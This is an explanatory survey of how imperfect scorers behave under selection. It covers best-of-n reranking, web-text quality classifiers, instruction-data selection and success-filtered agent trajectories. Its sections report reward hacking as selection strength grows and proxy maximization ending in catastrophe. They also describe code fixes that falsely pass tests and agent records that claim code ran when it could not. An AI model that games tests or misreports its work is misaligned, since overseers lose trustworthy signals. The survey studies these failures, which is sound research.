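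This leaves four regimes. As n grows, quality can keep improving or keep getting worse. It can also improve and then get worse, which Khalaf and colleagues call reward hacking, or get worse and then improve, which they call reward grokking. In their account, the regime depends on whether quality rises or falls with the score at the very bottom and top of the ranking. They use the theorem to tune n, since a single peak is easy to search for.

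The proof assumes that scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which amounts to replacing each score with the reply's quantile u. Best-of-n uses only the ranks, so this replacement doesn't affect it as long as there are no ties. A pass/fail test produces ties, so it cannot satisfy the assumption. For a rule that uses the size of the score, like the exponential tilt, the assumption changes the rule itself. The ruinous reply with a score of 10 ends up in the top 0.1%, only slightly above its neighbors, and a tilt on ranks favors it far less than a tilt on the original scores. The theory therefore leaves out the damage that a heavy tail can do through the size of its scores.

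The theorem also needs a condition that Khalaf and colleagues leave out. Their proof applies an older result about sign changes, which requires a fixed function, to a function that varies with the selection strength. A counterexample is easy to construct. Let the quality of a reply at quantile u be u − u¹⁰ + ½u¹⁰⁰. This has a lower and an upper limit, and it rises at both ends of the ranking, so Khalaf and colleagues' classification predicts steady improvement. The average quality of best-of-n is

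n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + ½ × n/(n + 100),

which is 0.41 for one draw, 0.53 for three, 0.31 for 50 and 0.46 for 1,000. Quality turns twice.

Gui, Shao and colleagues plot average true quality against the rank of the score. They prove that, as n grows, the average true quality of best-of-n can't change direction more times than this curve does. If the curve has a single peak, best-of-n quality has at most one too. In the counterexample, the curve rises, dips and rises again, and so does best-of-n quality.

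An extra draw matters only if it beats the current winner. Going from n draws to n + 1, the chance that the winner's rank moves from below a given level u to above it is uⁿ(1 − u), which is greatest at u = n/(n + 1). Whether the extra draw helps or hurts therefore depends mostly on the slope of the quality curve around the top 1/n of replies, which is the top tenth for 10 draws and the top 0.1% for 1,000. Because each value of n averages over a stretch of the curve, a plot of average quality against n can have fewer turns than the quality curve but not more.

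A rise followed by a fall also occurs outside reranking. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy reward does worse than an uninformed policy, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. An agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can beat the status quo even when its proxy carries little information. The paper's term for this is Goldilocks' law.

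### Predicting the turning point

To predict when selecting for higher scores will stop improving quality, a builder has to know how the scorer's large errors are distributed over good and bad outputs, as well as how large they get. Two scorers can produce scores with the same heavy tail, but selection stops working if the high scores come from errors and keeps working if they belong to exceptional outputs. The two cases look the same from the scores alone, so someone has to judge the quality of high-scoring outputs.

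Gui, Shao and colleagues tested what predicts the need for a cap on n, using 65 pairings of a reward model with a task. On one half of the data they computed the average quality of the eighth of outputs that the reward model scored highest, relative to the overall average. On the other half they checked whether a cap improved results. Low relative quality among the top-scored outputs separated the pairings that needed a cap from the others with an AUC of 0.98, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.97. A measure of how widely the top scores were spread, which needs no quality judgments, got 0.36. Few pairings needed a cap, and most of those were in code generation, so the small lead over ranking accuracy is weak evidence of a real difference. However, judging the top outputs can also indicate which values of n are at risk.

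How much of the top of the ranking needs judging depends on n. Gui, Shao and colleagues show that if two scorers differ only in the top fraction δ of the ranking, their best-of-n results differ by at most nδ times the range of quality. In the shop's example, a defect in the top 0.1% can change the result of best-of-16 by at most 1.6% of that range. This is also why tests with small n reveal little about large n, since they rarely reach the part of the ranking that large n depends on. The shop would need about 3,000 replies to the same message for a 95% chance of drawing the ruinous reply even once. The clone would have to write all of them, though people would have to read only the highest-scoring few.

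Predicting quality for more outputs than such a pool contains requires an assumption about the tail of the score distribution. Gui, Shao and colleagues suggest plotting, on a logarithmic scale, how quickly high scores become rare among the bad outputs. A curve that keeps steepening suggests continued improvement, a straight line suggests a plateau, and a curve that flattens out suggests an eventual return to average quality. However, the plot may miss a rare second source of error, such as a phrase that the scorer overrates. They therefore advise against extrapolating a rising quality curve past the number of outputs in the pool, since quality that is still rising at 1,000 draws may already be past its peak at 2,000.

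## Filtering pretraining text with a quality classifier

Most builders of language models apply their first scorer before training starts. The training text usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, many of which are repetitive, badly formatted or uninformative. A model that imitates this mixture will write like it, so builders try to improve the mixture. Nobody can read trillions of words, and grading every page with a large language model would cost too much, so builders score the pages with a small classifier. The score is a proxy for how much training on a page will improve the finished model, which no one can observe for a single page.

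### How the classifier ranks pages

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. The builder picks a small reference set of documents they consider good and takes an equal number of documents from the crawl. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier learns from these lists to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then scores every document in the crawl by its estimated probability of coming from the reference set. The builder sets a threshold so that a chosen fraction of documents score above it, and trains the language model only on those.

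A high score doesn't simply mean that a page resembles the reference set. A perfect classifier would give a document x the score

s(x) = R(x) / (R(x) + C(x)),

where R(x) is how common such documents are in the reference set and C(x) is how common they are in the crawl. The ranking therefore depends only on the ratio of the two. Suppose recipes make up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the crawl, while lecture notes make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the crawl. Recipes then score 0.67 and lecture notes 0.91, although the reference set contains ten times as many recipes.

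The builder also has to decide what unit to filter. Most filters keep or drop whole documents, so they can't remove one bad paragraph from a good page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared dropping documents with dropping individual tokens for a different purpose, removing medical knowledge from a model while sparing related knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering harmed biology less. In their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), token filtering reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. It is unclear whether this advantage carries over to quality filtering, because quality, unlike medical content, can hardly be judged from a single word.

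### What GPT-3, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu count as quality

For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the reference set consisted of Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) reports that Google's PaLM used Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, and that Meta's LLaMA used the pages that Wikipedia articles cite. DCLM, an open dataset from 2024, instead took its reference documents from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations and from a collection of synthetic examples for training assistants, so a page scores well if it reads like a helpful answer.

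FineWeb-Edu, another open dataset from 2024, uses grades from a large language model instead of a reference set. The model graded a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model learned to reproduce the grades. Builders usually keep pages that score at least 3. The scores imitate the larger model's grades, which may be too high. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026), students graded 100 pages by the same criteria, with three students per page, and their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The sample was not typical, though, because it contained pages whose classifier scores had changed most when the researchers rewrote the pages in another style.

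*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) argues that a quality filter always implies a value judgment about which text belongs in the training data, even if its builders treat it as neutral cleaning.

### Accuracy rises and then falls

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) was an early direct test of whether such a filter can be too strict. Gao trained a series of 1.3-billion-parameter models that differed only in how strictly he had filtered their training text. Each trained on 40 gigabytes of filtered Common Crawl, so a stricter filter required more raw pages to produce the same amount of text.

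Gao's classifier distinguished Common Crawl from an open imitation of WebText. Like GPT-3's filter, his drew a random threshold for each page instead of using a fixed one, so a page with score s is kept with probability (2 − s)^(−α), where a larger α makes the filter stricter. At α = 1, a page with a score of 0 has a 50% chance of being kept. At α = 8, its chance is 1 in 256, while a page with a score of 0.9 still has a 47% chance. Gao's six settings discarded between 41% and 93% of the pages, compared with about 98.7% for GPT-3's filter.

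Gao tested the models on 13 tasks without training them further on those tasks. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy rose and then fell. Some tasks showed no clear trend, because the models performed near chance or the results were too noisy. Most of the others followed the same pattern as the average, though accuracy peaked at different levels of filtering. On almost every task, the model trained on the most heavily filtered text was not the best. Gao's error bars account only for the limited number of test questions, not for variation between training runs, so the position of any single peak is uncertain.

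Gao suggested that the cause was the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Normally distributed regressional error would not produce this curve, because it slows the gains from stricter selection without reversing them. Heavy-tailed error can reverse them, but Gao's follow-up experiment suggests that the errors depend on the kind of page.

In that experiment, he measured how much book-like text each training set contained. The share stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of pages, then dropped sharply. A filter that recognized good writing in general should have increased the share, because bad web pages look nothing like books. Text resembling medical abstracts declined even earlier. The models got worse at a task that uses book-like passages only after the book-like text had declined, and their accuracy on questions about medical abstracts fell shortly after the medical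 text did.

The classifier evidently underrates books and medical papers because they don't look like pages that Reddit users share. This is closer to extremal than to regressional Goodhart. Across the whole crawl, pages that look like WebText tend to be better because most of the others are junk. Once most of the junk is gone, the remaining choice is between good pages of different kinds, and the score then depends more on the kind of page than on its quality. The averages used for single replies also miss part of the harm, since a model's abilities depend on the whole collection. Losing nearly all medical papers can hurt a model even if every page that replaces them is well written.

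### Mixed effects across subjects

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters to study training data choices, including filters. They trained one set of models on C4, a cleaned 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, after filtering it with the classifier that PaLM used. Unlike Gao, they let the training set shrink as the filter became stricter. They then fine-tuned each model on question answering. The table gives the percent change in performance compared with a model trained on all of C4.

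| Share of C4 kept | All questions | Books | Biomedical | Academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | +2.5 | −2.2 | +6.1 | +6.4 |
| 84% | +1.0 | −4.0 | +3.7 | −0.3 |
| 73% | +1.2 | −3.5 | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| 46% | +0.7 | −6.7 | +1.7 | +0.8 |
| 73%, without the highest-scoring text | −3.1 | +2.1 | −2.2 | −2.7 |

Every filter that removed low-scoring text improved performance on average, even though it left less text to train on, and the mildest filter helped most. The gains on biomedical questions shrank as the filter became stricter, much as Gao's results would suggest. But the classifier's scores for a subject's text did not reliably predict how filtering would affect performance on that subject. Performance on questions about books fell at every threshold, even though books are among the highest-scoring text. The mildest filter helped most on biomedical and academic questions, although text in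 those subjects gets low scores.

Filtering for quality also made the models more likely to write toxic text. One reason may be that books score high for quality and also contain more profanity and sexual content than other sources. This can't fully explain the increase, because removing the highest-scoring text also made the models more toxic.

Filtering with a separate toxicity classifier made models produce less toxic text but weakened other abilities. When Longpre and colleagues kept only the least toxic 61% of C4, performance on question answering fell by 2.7% on average, and the models became worse at recognizing toxic text. The models that recognized it best were trained on data without the least toxic pages. Developers would therefore need opposite filters for a polite chatbot and a content moderation model.

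### Removing bad text or resembling good text

Builders often explain that they would train on the reference set itself, but it is too small, so they use a quality filter to find similar text in the crawl. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this explanation by training models of 350 million parameters on progressively smaller top-scoring fractions of a web crawl, always with enough text to avoid repetition. They measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, and its loss on the reference set, meaning how badly it predicted the next token there.

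Accuracy generally rose as the filter kept a smaller fraction of the text, except that a reference set of mathematical web pages gave worse results once the filter became too strict. The loss on the reference set usually fell and then rose again as filtering became stricter. With some reference sets, the most strictly filtered model had a higher loss than a model trained on unfiltered crawl. If a model has fully learned its training text, its loss on the reference set equals a constant plus the KL divergence of the reference set from the training text. The rising loss therefore suggests that strict filtering moved the training text away from the reference set, and that the accompanying accuracy gains did not come from making the two more similar.

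The ratio in the classifier's formula explains why. A document gets a high score if it is much more common in the reference set than in the crawl, so reference documents that look like ordinary web pages also score low. Nait Saada and colleagues divided one of their reference sets into ten groups by score. As the filter became stricter, the models predicted the highest-scoring group better and the lowest-scoring group much worse.

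In another experiment, the researchers enlarged a small reference set by using it to select the top 20% of the crawl. This much larger collection became the new reference set. A model trained directly on this collection reached 50.1% accuracy, while a model trained on the top 1% of the crawl, as scored by a classifier built from the collection, reached 53.8%. Nait Saada and colleagues take this as evidence that filtered text can beat the reference set. But the reference set was itself a loosely filtered part of the crawl, so the comparison is partly between a strict filter and a loose one. It doesn't show that filtered web pages would beat a large collection chosen by hand.

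They conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text. The experiments show that resemblance to the reference set can't account for the gains, but they give weaker support to the removal of bad text as the main cause. If that were the whole explanation, the gains should level off once the bad text is gone, yet accuracy on ARC-Easy often kept improving at very small keep fractions. Part of the gain probably comes from another effect the paper reports, in which stricter filtering selects text closer to the benchmarks. A score that rises for this reason may be a poor measure of how well the model does in other uses.

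Nait Saada and colleagues also found that one classifier had learned to rate short documents as higher quality, because the documents in its reference set were shorter than typical crawl pages. The bias disappeared only when they trained the classifier on crawl documents matched in length to the reference documents.

### When no filter is the best filter

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filtering when text is scarce but computing power is plentiful. They randomly sampled 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered copies of the sample.

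| Filter | What it requires | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | few repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | a high score from a language detector | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | all of the above and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb's rules, no duplicates, and a high quality score | 2.1% |

Keeping the same fraction of text as DCLM-Baseline amounts to 3.9 nats of selection and leaves only about 14 million tokens. The researchers trained models of several sizes, starting at 15 million parameters, for many passes over the same text. They compared the models by average loss on three collections of relatively clean text.

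At low compute, the unfiltered pool gave the worst results. At 15 million parameters, the unfiltered pool seemed unlikely ever to catch up with any of the filters except DCLM-Baseline. From 330 million parameters upward, it gave better results than all five filters after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. DCLM-Baseline might have done worse because it had only 14 million tokens, so the researchers also tested it with 100 million, more than RefinedWeb had. The unfiltered pool still gave better results with enough compute.

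They then deliberately degraded the pool by adding pages with their words in random order, in some cases so many that only about a tenth of the documents remained intact. These pages hurt small models. The model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with them than without, except at the largest dose, where it had not caught up when training stopped. Mohri and colleagues think that a large model can handle good and bad text in separate parts of its network, so that the two don't interfere, while a small model lacks the capacity. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model with several tasks whose inputs don't overlap. Once the model has enough capacity for all of the tasks, it loses nothing by training on them together.

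### From 670 million tokens to the whole web

The training needed before the unfiltered pool wins grows quickly with the size of the pool. A one-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens before the pool beat RefinedWeb, about three passes over 2 billion tokens, and about ten over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated from these results to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, and estimate that the unfiltered text would win after about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations (FLOPs) of training. They put the largest current pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶, about 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ for 2030.

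Mohri and colleagues reached this estimate of 10³⁰ FLOPs in two ways, first by assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, then by assuming four passes over the text. They approximate the compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so 10³⁰ FLOPs corresponds to a model with about 17 trillion parameters under the first assumption and about 170 trillion under the second. The estimate also extrapolates across a factor of 24,000 in pool size, and it compares the raw crawl only with RefinedWeb.

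### What the loss leaves out

The loss measures how well a model predicts the next token given the text before it, and a few sentences usually make clear whether a page is a textbook or spam. A model trained on both can then continue the textbook as a textbook. Without those first sentences, it can't tell which kind of page to write and will produce junk about as often as the pool contained it. Mohri and colleagues saw a sign of this problem in their experiment with scrambled pages, which lowered the average loss but gave no advantage in predicting a document's first token. Their results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same trends. None of their models went through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

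Nor does scale remove the harm from false statements that look like good text. Mohri and colleagues analyze this with a model that answers a question by letting similar training examples vote. Let p be the share of votes for the right answer before filtering. Let r be the rate at which the filter keeps wrong examples divided by the rate at which it keeps right ones. Filtering then lowers the loss on that question by

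−ln(p + (1 − p) × r).

If half of the votes are right and the filter keeps wrong examples half as often as right ones, the loss falls by 0.29. If 90% of the votes are right, the same filter lowers it by only 0.05. A classifier that judges style would keep "The capital of France is Copenhagen" as readily as the true sentence, so r is 1 and the filter doesn't lower the loss. If r is above 1, the filter keeps wrong examples more often than right ones and raises the loss. In a small search of Common Crawl on four subjects, passages that supported the right answer to a test question outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. A filter therefore has little to correct on these subjects, but this result can't be extended to topics on which the web is mostly wrong.

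### Filters at ordinary compute

Filters still seem to help at the scale of current training runs. Among the 2.7-billion-parameter German language models in *From Data to Device* (2026), the one trained on text that the filters had rejected did worst on German tasks, and simple cleaning rules brought a considerable improvement. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that separate quality classifiers for 20 languages improved multilingual models.

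These findings are compatible with those of Mohri and colleagues because the experiments held different things fixed. Gao gave each filter as much raw text as it needed, so a stricter filter did not reduce the amount of training text. Mohri and colleagues fixed the raw text and increased the compute, so a stricter filter meant training on fewer pages more times. A builder with more web text than they have the compute to train on is in Gao's position and uses the filter to choose which pages to train on. The case for a looser filter gets stronger as compute catches up with the supply of text. How strict a filter should be at a given budget remains uncertain. Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the best fraction of text to keep across different model sizes and lengths of training, and found no clear trend once they allowed for noise.

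### Whose text the filters remove

Quality filtering can raise average benchmark scores while removing particular writers from the data. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to find out who had made them, then applied ten filters to pages from the same sites. Some of the quality classifiers acted as topic filters, so they removed text from different occupations at different rates.

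Simple rules also removed pages unevenly. The rules about length, repetition and symbols that DeepMind had used for its Gopher model removed 47% of pages from women's fashion sites but only 19% from law sites. They removed 42% of pages by jewelry designers and 16% by counsellors. Regions differed less, with 31% of pages removed for Eastern Asia and 26% for Northern Europe. When Lucy and colleagues read pages from some of the heavily filtered topics, they found many product lists that had probably consisted mostly of pictures. Software that detects English can also drop English pages from countries where another language dominates, because it treats each page as having only one language.

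Style affects the score even when the information stays the same. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores rose in all 26 subject areas they checked. About 6 or 7% of pages went from rejected to accepted. Some of the rewritten pages may have been clearer, so not every reversal is an error. But people can use the same method to get a message into future training data, which is a case of adversarial Goodhart.

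Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. A classifier flagged it in 0.03% of documents in FineWeb, a large web dataset, and in 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, the educational selection from FineWeb, about a thirtieth as much. The researchers also ran 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans.

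These numbers depend on a detector that makes many mistakes. When Deas and colleagues had native speakers check flagged documents from C4, they confirmed features of African American Language in only 23% to 45% of them, depending on how confident the detector was. Many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names. The comparison of filters used only documents that the detector flagged with at least 80% confidence, and the native speakers confirmed less than a third of those in C4. Part of the measured bias may therefore come from filters reasonably rejecting such lists.

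Deas and colleagues also ran the filters on text from known sources. Most filters scored transcripts of everyday conversation in African American Language higher than song lyrics or social media posts. Such transcripts are rare on the web, so a fairer filter alone could not give a model much everyday speech to imitate.

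## Choosing demonstrations and instruction examples

A model trained only on web text may answer a question with more questions, because some web pages are lists of questions. Builders therefore train it further on examples of the behavior they want. In instruction tuning, each example pairs a request with a response. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, each example records a full attempt, including every command and its result. These datasets contain between a thousand and a few million examples, far fewer than the pages in a web crawl. Builders can therefore use slower scorers than a web-text classifier, such as a person, a large language model or a test that runs the finished code.

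### A thousand examples chosen by hand

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested how few fine-tuning examples a model needs. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, the researchers wrote 200, and 50 came from an existing instruction dataset.

LIMA took the top answer to a highly rated Stack Exchange question if the answer had a score of at least 10, then dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, or written in the first person. Votes were unreliable on Reddit, because witty comments often get more of them than serious ones, so LIMA used hand-picked stories from there.

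Crowd workers compared answers to 300 prompts from Zhou and colleagues' model with those of other systems from April 2023. They rated its answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that of an earlier OpenAI model trained on human feedback in 65%. It also did better than a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style.

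A separate experiment compared smaller models trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers with ones trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. ChatGPT graded the models' responses from 1 to 6, and filtering raised the score by half a point. Because the two sets were the same size, this is a fair test of the filter as a whole, but the filter combined votes with rules about length and style, and the gain could have come from any of them.

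### A language model as the rater

Alpaca is a public dataset of 52,000 instruction examples whose responses an OpenAI model wrote, often with mistakes. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each response from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. Keeping 17.7% of the data amounts to 1.73 nats of selection, slightly less than best-of-16 sampling.

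On all four sets of test prompts, GPT-4 rated the model trained on the kept examples above one trained on all of Alpaca. It also rated that model above one trained on 9,000 randomly chosen examples. Three people compared larger versions of the filtered and full-data models on 160 prompts, and the filtered model won 63, lost 33 and tied 64.

The results were less favorable on tests with fixed answers. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the smaller filtered model scored 38.8%, against 40.9% for the full data and 36.9% for the random subset. Selecting examples by rating therefore worked better than selecting them at random, but not well enough to make up for losing the other 43,000. The filter also removed 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of the dataset overall, and the model showed no advantage in coding. A rater that judges one example at a time can't detect when a subject is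 losing too many of its examples.

### What the longest responses reveal about ratings

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, used a much cruder rule, fine-tuning Llama 2 on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. With GPT-4 as judge, this model beat both a model trained on all of Alpaca and one trained on its 1,000 best-rated examples. It won 46% of comparisons and lost 28% against a model trained on the 1,000 hand-picked LIMA examples.

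ChatGPT gave most of these long responses only 3.5, so the AlpaGasus threshold would have rejected them. The rating and the length rule chose almost entirely different examples, and judges preferred the model trained on those chosen by length. One explanation is that ChatGPT rated the accuracy of a response rather than its effect on a model trained on it. A correct one-line answer can get full marks but teach a model little about writing long, helpful responses.

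Another possibility is that the judges simply like long answers. Zhao and colleagues tested this by forcing the competing models to write answers of similar length, and the judges still preferred the model trained on long examples. They also collected 425 judgments from people told to ignore length, and 71% favored that model over the one trained on all of Alpaca. On factual and reasoning benchmarks, however, it did only about as well as the model trained on the best-rated examples.

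These results suggest that much of the gain was in presentation, which can sway a judge even when the answer is wrong. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on the LIMA examples with one trained on 1,000 math problems, using GPT-4o as the judge. The LIMA model won more comparisons even though it got many math questions wrong.

Length is not a general measure of quality either. The LIMA examples were on average more than twice as long as the longest Alpaca examples, but the model trained on them was less preferred. The length rule probably worked on Alpaca because many of its responses were too brief. In the furniture shop, the longest chats are likely to be complaints the agents failed to settle.

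Zhao and colleagues included random subsets of 1,000 examples as a control. With Google's PaLM 2 as judge, models trained on the longest Alpaca responses beat those trained on random examples in 72% of comparisons and lost in 10%. Selection helped less on Evol-Instruct, where the average example was already good, with 40% wins and 31% losses.

### Larger pools make a bad score worse

Later studies tested selection on datasets closer in size to those behind deployed models. One common score measures difficulty by asking how much the question helps a model to predict the answer. As Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, define it,

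difficulty = loss on the answer given the question / loss on the answer alone.

If adding the question to the prompt lowers the answer's loss per token from 2.0 to 1.2, the difficulty is 0.6. If it lowers the loss only to 1.9, the difficulty is 0.95, and the method would favor that example because the model still has something to learn from it. But an answer unrelated to its question also scores near 1.

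Xia and colleagues tried several methods that, like this one, use the model itself as the scorer. They tested them on two datasets, one with about a million conversations and the other with about 440,000. Nearly all the methods struggled to clearly beat random selection. Rating examples individually had worked well on small datasets from a single source, but on data from mixed sources the variety of the selected set mattered more.

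Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, compared methods for selecting 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 (3.0 nats of selection) and from the full pool of 5.8 million (6.4 nats). The table gives average scores on seven tests for models trained on the selected examples.

| Selection rule | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
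| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Highest difficulty | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Closest to sample questions from the test task | 46.4 | 50.5 |

A larger pool contains more extreme examples for a selection rule to pick. If the rule picks the examples with the highest loss, these are often garbled or odd. Choosing examples that resemble the test task continued to help as the pool grew, but the builder must know the task in advance. Ivison and colleagues trained three models for each random baseline and only one for each other method, so differences of a point or two mean little.

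The averages also hide opposite effects on different benchmarks. With the smaller pool, the difficulty rule raised the score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges chat answers, from 18.4 to 45.9. But it lowered the score on a reading comprehension test from 83.5 to 57.9.

### Rating-based selection since 2025

Newer methods show gains, though the comparisons differ. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that several methods that keep 10% of the data beat training on all of it in nearly every evaluation. The difficulty score again did better on AlpacaEval, while another method did better on reasoning tasks, so the choice of score partly determines which skill improves.

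Comparing a selected subset only with the full dataset can't separate the effect of which examples were chosen from the effect of how many there were. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) also tests random subsets of 1% to 15% of Alpaca. Models trained on these always did worse than the full-data model, while models trained on the paper's own selection did better. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) scores examples using a validation set and compares every method with a random selection of the same size. The method beat random selection, but only slightly when the pool already matched the target data.

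To keep subjects from disappearing during selection, *LASER* (2025) chooses examples across the different kinds of request and scores each kind differently. This beat other methods in almost all settings. It brought no significant gain on a pool dominated by two of the seven kinds of request, though the researchers tested only one such pool.

Selecting examples by score does not always help. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek. They scored examples, giving 40% of the weight to signs that the writer had gone back and corrected a step, and the rest to checking, flowing prose and length. They used this score to select 15,607 of 59,107 examples, but the resulting model did no better than one trained on the same number drawn at random.

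### Keeping only the attempts that succeeded

For coding and other agent tasks, the simplest filter is whether the attempt succeeded. A builder typically runs automated tests on the agent's code and keeps the record of the attempt if they pass. This usually discards some attempts. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), seven models using three kinds of agent software made 1,794 attempts at command-line tasks, and 610 succeeded.

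Suppose the furniture shop wants an agent that repairs its website and has 1,000 records of contractors' attempts to fix bugs. In 200 of them the contractor fixed the bug, and those all pass the shop's test. The test also passes 40 of the 800 failures (5%), perhaps because the bug disappears only for the one order number that the test uses. The shop keeps the 240 attempts that pass, of which 40 are bad demonstrations. Filtering has cut the share of failures from four in five to one in six, but it has raised the share of false fixes that pass the test from one in 25 to one in six.

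If p is the true success rate and f the test's false-pass rate, the share of bad demonstrations among those kept is

f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p)).

| True success rate | Sound attempts kept | False passes kept | Bad share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 17% |
| 5% | 50 | 48 | 49% |
| 1% | 10 | 50 | 83% |

The same test is therefore much less trustworthy on hard tasks. Suppose the 1,000 attempts are ten at each of 100 bugs, and the contractors always fix 20 of the bugs and never fix the other 80. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. About 32 of the unsolved bugs therefore appear in the kept data, with only false fixes. The other 48 are missing from it, so the clone learns nothing about the problems where it most needs training.

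A difficulty filter can make this worse. *SWE-Master* (2026), a paper on a coding agent, discarded failed attempts and left out every software issue that all or none of the attempts had solved, to keep those of learnable difficulty. On the shop's bugs, this rule would remove the 20 real fixes and keep only the 32 bugs with false fixes. Real bugs are seldom so sharply divided, but an issue with one success in ten attempts deserves a closer look than an issue with five.

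Solutions can often reach the correct answer by luck. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,000 solutions by a mathematics model, and Claude judged the reasoning to be flawed in 26% of those with a correct answer. These were the model's own samples, but a filter that checks only the final answer would miss the same flaws in anyone's solutions. When the researchers removed the half of the correct solutions that a step-by-step scorer rated lowest, they removed 66% of the flawed ones but also about 44% of the sound ones. About 18% of the remaining solutions were still flawed.

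### Learning from failed attempts

Keeping only successful attempts also removes useful behavior. A failed attempt may contain a careful diagnosis that a successful run through an easy task lacks. According to *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work on the command line, this filter can remove the failed installations, version conflicts and dead ends that a model could learn to recover from.

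Some dataset builders judge how the agent worked as well as how the attempt ended. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) used a language model to read the full record of each attempt and decide whether to keep it. Under its instructions, the model can keep an incomplete attempt if the agent stopped honestly at an obstacle it had not solved. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes repairing records instead of dropping them, for example by deleting irrelevant steps.

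*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compared these filters directly on agents that learn to fine-tune other models. Filtering by outcome alone gave an overall score of 26.1, and filtering by behavior alone gave 30.7. Combining them did much better than using either alone. Outcome filtering improved results in eight of 12 settings, one more than behavior filtering, but in two settings the agent never completed a successful training run. The comparison doesn't show how much each filter adds over a random draw of the same size.

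If nobody can run the code, the builder has to rely on a score. *ZGCM-1* (2026) scored 277,298 software records of this kind and kept the top 30,000. A record scored lower if it claimed that code had run successfully when there was no environment to run it in. The project also allowed no more than 800 records from each code repository, which keeps any one repository from dominating the data.

### How to check a filter

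The most direct check is to have people compare kept and rejected items without knowing which is which. The shop could draw 100 kept and 100 rejected repairs, shuffle them, hide the test results and ask programmers which ones fix the bug. About 17 of the kept repairs would be false fixes. Even a sample of 20 kept repairs would include at least one false fix 97% of the time. The rejected repairs would show what useful material the filter discards, including failed repairs with a good diagnosis. Reviewers need enough time to test each repair, because people have trouble spotting fluent mistakes, as Chen and colleagues point out about strong models' responses.

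A different check for the finished model is to compare it with one trained on a random subset of the same size. The two subsets should match in tokens as well as examples, since 1,000 long responses contain far more training text than 1,000 average ones. Another useful control is a subset chosen by length alone, because an expensive rater that does no better may not be worth paying for.

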